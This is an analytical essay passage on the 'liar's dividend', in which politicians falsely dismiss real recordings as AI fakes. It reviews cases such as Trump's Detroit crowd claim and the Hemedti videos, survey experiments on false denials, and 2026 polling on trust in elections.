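### Denying an opponent's support

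Trump, Stone, Thiagarajan and Ardol were each trying to escape blame for something they had said or done. A politician can also dismiss evidence of an opponent's popularity as fake, which bears much more directly on whether voters will accept an election result.

On August 7, 2024, Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, stepped off her plane at a Detroit aircraft hangar in front of a crowd that her campaign estimated at 15,000. Four days later Trump wrote that she had "CHEATED at the airport" and added, "There was nobody at the plane, and she 'A.I.'d' it". An NPR reporter at the event saw thousands of people, and other news organizations and members of the crowd photographed the scene from many angles. The Harris campaign said that a staff member had taken the disputed picture and that nobody had altered it with AI.

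Joffe-Block (2024) reported for NPR that Farid ran the picture through two computer models and found no sign of AI or other manipulation. Farid said the lighting and compression made it look odd, and that the distorted hands people pointed to online came from a low-resolution copy.

Thousands of people witnessed the event, compared with perhaps two or three for a leaked phone call, so the denial should have been very easy to refute. Even so, people went on arguing about the picture. When a reporter told Trump that his claim had been disproved, he didn't withdraw it but said, "Well I can't say what was there, who was there." Mert Bayar, a researcher at the University of Washington, thought the claim probably appealed to supporters who already believed that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election, but nobody measured how many people Trump persuaded.

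When Trump said Harris had "cheated", he was accusing her of forging evidence of her support, which resembles the accusation that officials forge votes. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that Trump was preparing to reject a defeat, since supporters who believe a televised crowd did not exist will easily believe that Pennsylvania's returns are fake. Crowds are a poor predictor of votes, but a voter who thinks Harris's crowds are invented will expect her to lose and be suspicious if she wins. Hasen told a panel that week that voters who think anything might be faked will "distrust their own instincts as to what the truth is".

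Sanders's prediction was never tested, because Trump won. The Harris campaign also gave people some reason to be wary of crowd pictures. It compared one of its rallies in Atlanta with a Trump rally at the same venue, using authentic but misleading images of Trump's crowd from before the seats had filled.

Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army claimed that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the RSF leader known as Hemedti, was dead and that new recordings of him were AI fakes. Some well-known politicians repeated the claim. A forensic analysis that Witness arranged found one of the recordings, from May 2023, very likely authentic. In a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organization, 47.4% of the 378 people who had seen a later video of Hemedti distrusted it or were unsure about it.

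That is far more doubt than Ardol created, although a survey and a set of replies are not really comparable. Mohamed attributes the rumor's success partly to wishful thinking. Many people hated Hemedti or hoped his death would end the war, but hardly anyone had reason to want Ardol to be innocent. If that explanation is right, a politician may more easily make supporters doubt an enemy's strength than make the general public doubt a confession.

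### Denials that leave no record

A denial can be counted as false only after someone has shown that the recording is real, so the most successful denials are likely to be missing from any list of cases. Stone, for example, blamed "AI manipulation" again when Mediaite obtained audio of him apparently discussing the assassination of Democrats. Mediaite's *Here's The Tape of Roger Stone Discussing Assassination of Democrats* relies on an unnamed source for evidence that the audio is real. The Journalist's Resource says a candidate in Turkey dismissed a real, compromising video as a deepfake, but it gives no proof that the video was real. Either denial could be an example of the liar's dividend or an honest complaint about a forgery.

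The known cases show that politicians have used the tactic in several countries with very different politics. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, adds that Myanmar's army has dismissed real evidence of human rights violations as fake. It is harder to say whether politicians are using the tactic more often. Reporters have known what to look for since Chesney and Citron named the liar's dividend, and a remark by Trump about a window gets much more coverage than a denial by a county commissioner. Nobody has counted how often politicians admit to damaging authentic recordings, and a rate can't be calculated without that count.

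The cases are even less informative about whether denials work. Thiagarajan lost the finance ministry after denying two clips, but he might have lost his cabinet seat entirely if he had admitted to them. Trump won the election after calling the Detroit photograph fake, and might have won by the same margin without mentioning it. To find the effect of a denial, a researcher has to compare people who heard it with similar people who learned of the same scandal but didn't hear the denial.

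## Experiments and surveys on false claims of fakery and on public trust

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, made that comparison in five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians (two Democrats and two Republicans) who had left office and weren't running again. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a statement falsely calling the story misinformation. The researchers had made up the statement and told everyone so at the end.

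They wrote two kinds of denial. The first, "informational uncertainty", claims that nobody can know what is real any more. They based it on remarks like the one Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, made when dismissing an Amnesty International report: "You can forge anything these days." The second, "oppositional rallying", blames opponents or the media for the story and calls on supporters to unite in defence. One model for it was Jim Fouts, an American mayor who accused his opponents of releasing "phony tapes" to spoil a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, although experts had confirmed that the tapes were authentic.

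The researchers measured support by asking participants how much they agreed that they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them and donate money. They put the four answers on a common scale and averaged them into an index. Effects on this index are in standard deviations, which are based on how much people's answers vary. Political psychologists tend to call an effect of 0.1 small and one of 0.2 medium.

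### Denying a written report

Study 1 had 2,503 participants, and Study 4 repeated it 21 months later with 4,432. About half watched a short clip of the remark and the rest read a transcript. Among the transcript readers, informational uncertainty raised support by 0.19 standard deviations in Study 1 and 0.24 in Study 4, and oppositional rallying raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. In Study 1, about 44% of the readers who saw no response disagreed that they would support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. In Study 4, the share fell from 58% to about 49%. These are large shifts for one short statement, though many of the people who shifted probably became neutral rather than supportive.

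The denials also worked on people from the other party. When Schiff and colleagues pooled their text experiments, oppositional rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing one. This fits poorly with Charles and Somin's view that misinformation stems from voters' demand for stories that flatter their side, since a Democrat has no obvious partisan reason to want a Republican's excuse. But most people in the opposing party moved only from strong to milder disapproval, which wouldn't win the politician many votes.

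The experiments may overstate what a politician could gain by denying a newspaper story. To keep the text and video versions comparable, the researchers removed most signs of where the material came from. A reader who knows that The Washington Post published a quotation has more reason to believe it than someone reading an unsourced transcript in a survey. Participants also read the denial right after the remark, but a real denial may come days later and compete with further reporting.

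### Apologies, plain denials and fact-checks

Study 3 compared three replies to a written report, with 2,996 participants, because any reply might be better than silence. A claim of misinformation that appealed to informational uncertainty produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology. A plain denial, which didn't mention misinformation, did not do significantly better than an apology. But the difference between the plain denial and the claim of misinformation was only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

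That small gap is a problem for Hasen's argument. If "I never said it" works about as well as "you can't trust anything these days", then fakes have added little to the old tactic of denial. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that plain denials may work better now than they used to because people already distrust what they read. Nobody ran the same experiment decades ago, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

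In Study 2, some participants read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim. The fact-check eliminated the gain in support, which is encouraging, but the gain in that test was only 0.08 standard deviations and barely significant. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether a fact-check could undo a more successful denial.

### Denying a video

The video results are the most relevant to deepfakes, and in those the denials raised support in only one of four tests. In Study 1, neither informational uncertainty nor oppositional rallying raised support. In Study 4, oppositional rallying raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but informational uncertainty again did not.

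The kind of denial that failed is stronger evidence against Hasen's prediction than the number of failures. He predicts that people will stop trusting what they see and hear. Informational uncertainty is the denial that appeals directly to that distrust, but it failed against video both times. The one denial that worked also gave people an enemy to blame. However, the results fit Hasen's view that Trump's denial of the "Access Hollywood" tape failed because people knew what they had seen.

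Oppositional rallying worked in Study 4 but not in Study 1, and the researchers could not separate three possible explanations. More people knew about deepfakes by Study 4, as the share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%. Study 4 also took place just after the 2022 midterms, when party feeling was high, and drew its participants from a different survey company. In their Brookings commentary, Schiff and colleagues suggested that false deepfake claims might become more effective as awareness grows, as Chesney and Citron predicted, but two surveys are weak evidence for a trend.

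The failures are open to challenge too. A politician denying the written report only had to call the story untrue, but one denying the video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake. That is a bigger claim, which may account for some of the difference between text and video.

The age of the data is an even bigger limitation. Fieldwork ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most participants had probably seen little convincing AI video. A viewer in 2026 has more reason to believe the same denial. The experiments are therefore good evidence that video was hard to deny in 2021 and 2022, but much weaker evidence that it still is.

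It is unclear how well the results carry over to politicians in office. Voters may have firmer opinions of them, which would make a denial less likely to change minds, but these politicians also have allies who can repeat it. The scandals were all offensive remarks. A politician facing evidence of a bribe might find voters harder to reassure, or might gain more from a successful lie.

If denying a video doesn't work, it may not help honest politicians either. Schiff and colleagues point out that someone who correctly calls a video a deepfake may get no "truth-teller's dividend." Candidates who complained about AI attack ads in 2026 would have had good reason to worry about that.

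### A newer test with video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it premature to conclude that video is safe from false denials. They noted that half the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, and that people tend to believe what they have encountered before. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany a real clip of a state legislator, either a Texas Republican or a Connecticut Democrat, slurring their words. Participants were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake, appealing to informational uncertainty, or apologized.

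The deepfake claim did far better than the apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, participants gave the Texan an average of 4.39 after the claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the Connecticut legislator 4.07 and 3.01. The overall difference is about one standard deviation. That is roughly ten times the advantage over an apology that Schiff and colleagues found for written reports, although the two teams measured different things.

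This is the best evidence so far that a false denial can help a politician who was caught on video, but comparing denial with an apology makes denial look more effective than it may be. A politician who apologizes has admitted to being drunk at work, while one who says nothing leaves it as an allegation. Since no participant saw a politician who stayed silent, much of the gap could come from the harm done by confessing. The participants were also mostly students, with an average age of about 30, and none had a stake in Texas or Connecticut politics.

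Participants also rated how likely each clip was to be technically manipulated, with 4 meaning undecided. The Texan's clip scored 5.21 after the deepfake claim and 4.09 after the apology, and the Connecticut legislator's scored 4.12 and 3.32. An apology tells viewers that the video is real, so here too it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the denial. But viewers who had heard a false denial were, on average, at best undecided about whether an authentic recording was real.

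Grohmann and colleagues estimated that the belief that the video was manipulated explained only about a sixth of the politicians' advantage in leadership ratings, or 0.20 of 1.22 points. In the American research, belief in the scandal did not fall significantly in Studies 1, 2 and 4, even where support rose. Belief dropped only in Study 5, where the researchers asked more clearly whether the politician "really said" the words. It was 44% with no response, 36% after informational uncertainty and 35% after oppositional rallying. Some people may reward a politician for fighting back, or for sharing their dislike of the press, without being persuaded that the evidence is fake. That would still be a liar's dividend, but it wouldn't depend on the collapse of trust in recordings that Hasen describes.

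Neither team tested audio on its own. This is a serious gap because several of the best-known denials concern leaked phone calls, and Mohamed's collection of replies to one of them, in Sudan, has no comparison group.

### Does a false denial make people distrust everything?

Hasen, following Nyhan, expects people to discount true information along with false. Schiff and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking participants whether they trusted the media and thought it reported the news fairly. Compared with silence, neither kind of denial lowered trust, whether the scandal was presented in text or video. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but a plain denial had almost the same effect. The most likely explanation is that an apology raises trust by confirming that the reporters were right.

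In the German experiment, too, trust in the media was no different after a deepfake claim than after an apology. Participants who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media a little less, but that could easily be because people who already distrust the media are quicker to suspect a video.

These results count against the idea that each false denial visibly damages public trust, but they don't rule out slow damage. Only 23% to 33% of the Americans who saw no denial said they trusted the media, so trust had limited room to fall further, and Hasen is worried about years of fakes and denials rather than a single one. Both teams also asked about the media in general, so their results don't show whether people can become much more suspicious of videos while still trusting a newspaper.

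Warnings about misinformation may do more harm than politicians' false denials. Grohmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which awareness of misinformation made people find accurate information less credible. This is closer to the effect Chesney and Citron feared public education would have, and it can occur without a politician lying.

In October 2026, 43% of voters said that AI ads had fooled them during the campaign, according to Rafferty (2026), in *Scripps News poll*; an earlier version of the story put the figure at 40%. The figure is hard to interpret because people can't report a deception they never discovered, and some who say they were fooled may be wrong. It also doesn't measure how many real recordings voters have rejected, which is the number needed to test Hasen's argument. Still, a voter who remembers being fooled may be more willing to believe a politician who says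 a recording is fake.

### Trust in the 2026 vote count

In July 2026, before the midterms, Republicans and Democrats were unusually close in their confidence that the elections would be fair and accurate, at 55% and 58% respectively (Pew Research Center, 2026). Two years earlier, the figures were 47% and 77%. Other polls also pointed to a decline in confidence since 2024. Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) reported that 66% of Americans trusted their state or local government to run a fair and accurate election, down from 76% in October 2024.

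The gap reopened after the Democrats won. *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) draws on a Pew survey of 7,692 voters between November 9 and 15. The figures below group these voters by the party they backed for the House of Representatives, as reported in *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026).

| Share of voters who said that | Backed a Democrat | Backed a Republican |
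|---|---|---|
| The elections were run well nationwide | 97% | 63% |
| They were confident in the count of their own ballot | 98% | 81% |
| They were confident in the national count of polling-place ballots | 97% | 76% |
| They were confident in the national count of absentee and mail ballots | 94% | 44% |

Republican voters had much less faith in other people's mail ballots than in their own vote. They felt the same way after the 2022 midterms, when 41% trusted the nationwide count of mail ballots. The share rose by three points in the four years between the surveys, while video generators improved greatly.

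The States United Democracy Center, which works with state officials on elections, surveyed the same 1,222 people just before and just after the midterms. According to its *Survey*, the share of Democrats confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%, while the share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%. These shifts came from people learning who had won, since the supply of deepfakes can hardly have changed much in those few weeks.

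The losing side's answers matter most for Hasen because elections depend on losers' consent. In polling by the University of California San Diego, only 52% of Republicans trusted that votes had been counted accurately, compared with more than 80% after Trump's victory in 2024. NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) reported that fewer than half of Republican voters called the midterms "free and fair", even though Trump had initially accepted the results. Hasen is right that losers' consent is fragile, but it was already fragile in March 2021, when only about a quarter of Republicans thought Biden had won fairly and most people could not yet make a convincing fake. If AI has lowered trust in results since then, the effect is too small to distinguish from the changes in trust that follow a win or a loss.

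### From doubting a recording to doubting a result

Hasen's argument also requires that doubt about recordings lead to doubt about election results, which is still an inference. Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted a vote count, and the polls on vote counts don't show whether people who doubt the counts also distrust recordings.

Some related research makes the link plausible. In *False failures, real distrust*, Americans who saw a deepfake of an infrastructure failure distrusted the government slightly more than those who didn't (3.48 against 3.19 on average). The same experiment found no difference in Singapore. The American result was barely statistically significant, and it concerns people who saw a fake, not voters who refuse to believe a real video of ballot counting.

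Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca (2025) came closer to the question in *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy*. They planned an experiment with about 3,500 Australians in December 2025 on how the use of AI affects confidence in elections and views of their integrity. But the experiment is about AI's use in politics rather than doubt about authentic recordings. To test Hasen's link directly, researchers would have to show people real footage of a vote count, give some of them a reason to think it was fake, and ask everyone whether they accepted the result.

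### Was the threat to elections overestimated?

In a 2025 review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that AI's predicted effects on the 2024 elections did not appear, and that research on persuasion explains why. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta ads in the 2024 US presidential race, yet experiments usually find that political advertising has tiny effects. One analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choices in general elections was zero. When researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or belief that the election was legitimate.

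Forgers face the same difficulties as advertisers, including getting noticed. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that posts with deepfakes drew fewer views than other posts across the political spectrum, and that the accounts that shared the most deepfakes mostly had modest followings.

This is a strong argument against the fear that deepfakes will deceive voters on a large scale, but it applies much less well to the liar's dividend. A politician caught on tape already has the public's attention, and reporters will carry the denial for free. The politician is also asking supporters to keep an opinion they already hold, so the same resistance to persuasion that hinders advertisers helps the politician.

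But the review suggests a limit on the dividend. Simon and Altay stress that party loyalty, identity and other long-standing influences mainly determine how people vote, and that new information usually shifts opinions only slightly. If so, many scandals lose a politician few votes, and a false denial can't win back more than were lost. They also warn that alarm about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy, a warning that applies to some of Hasen's own predictions.
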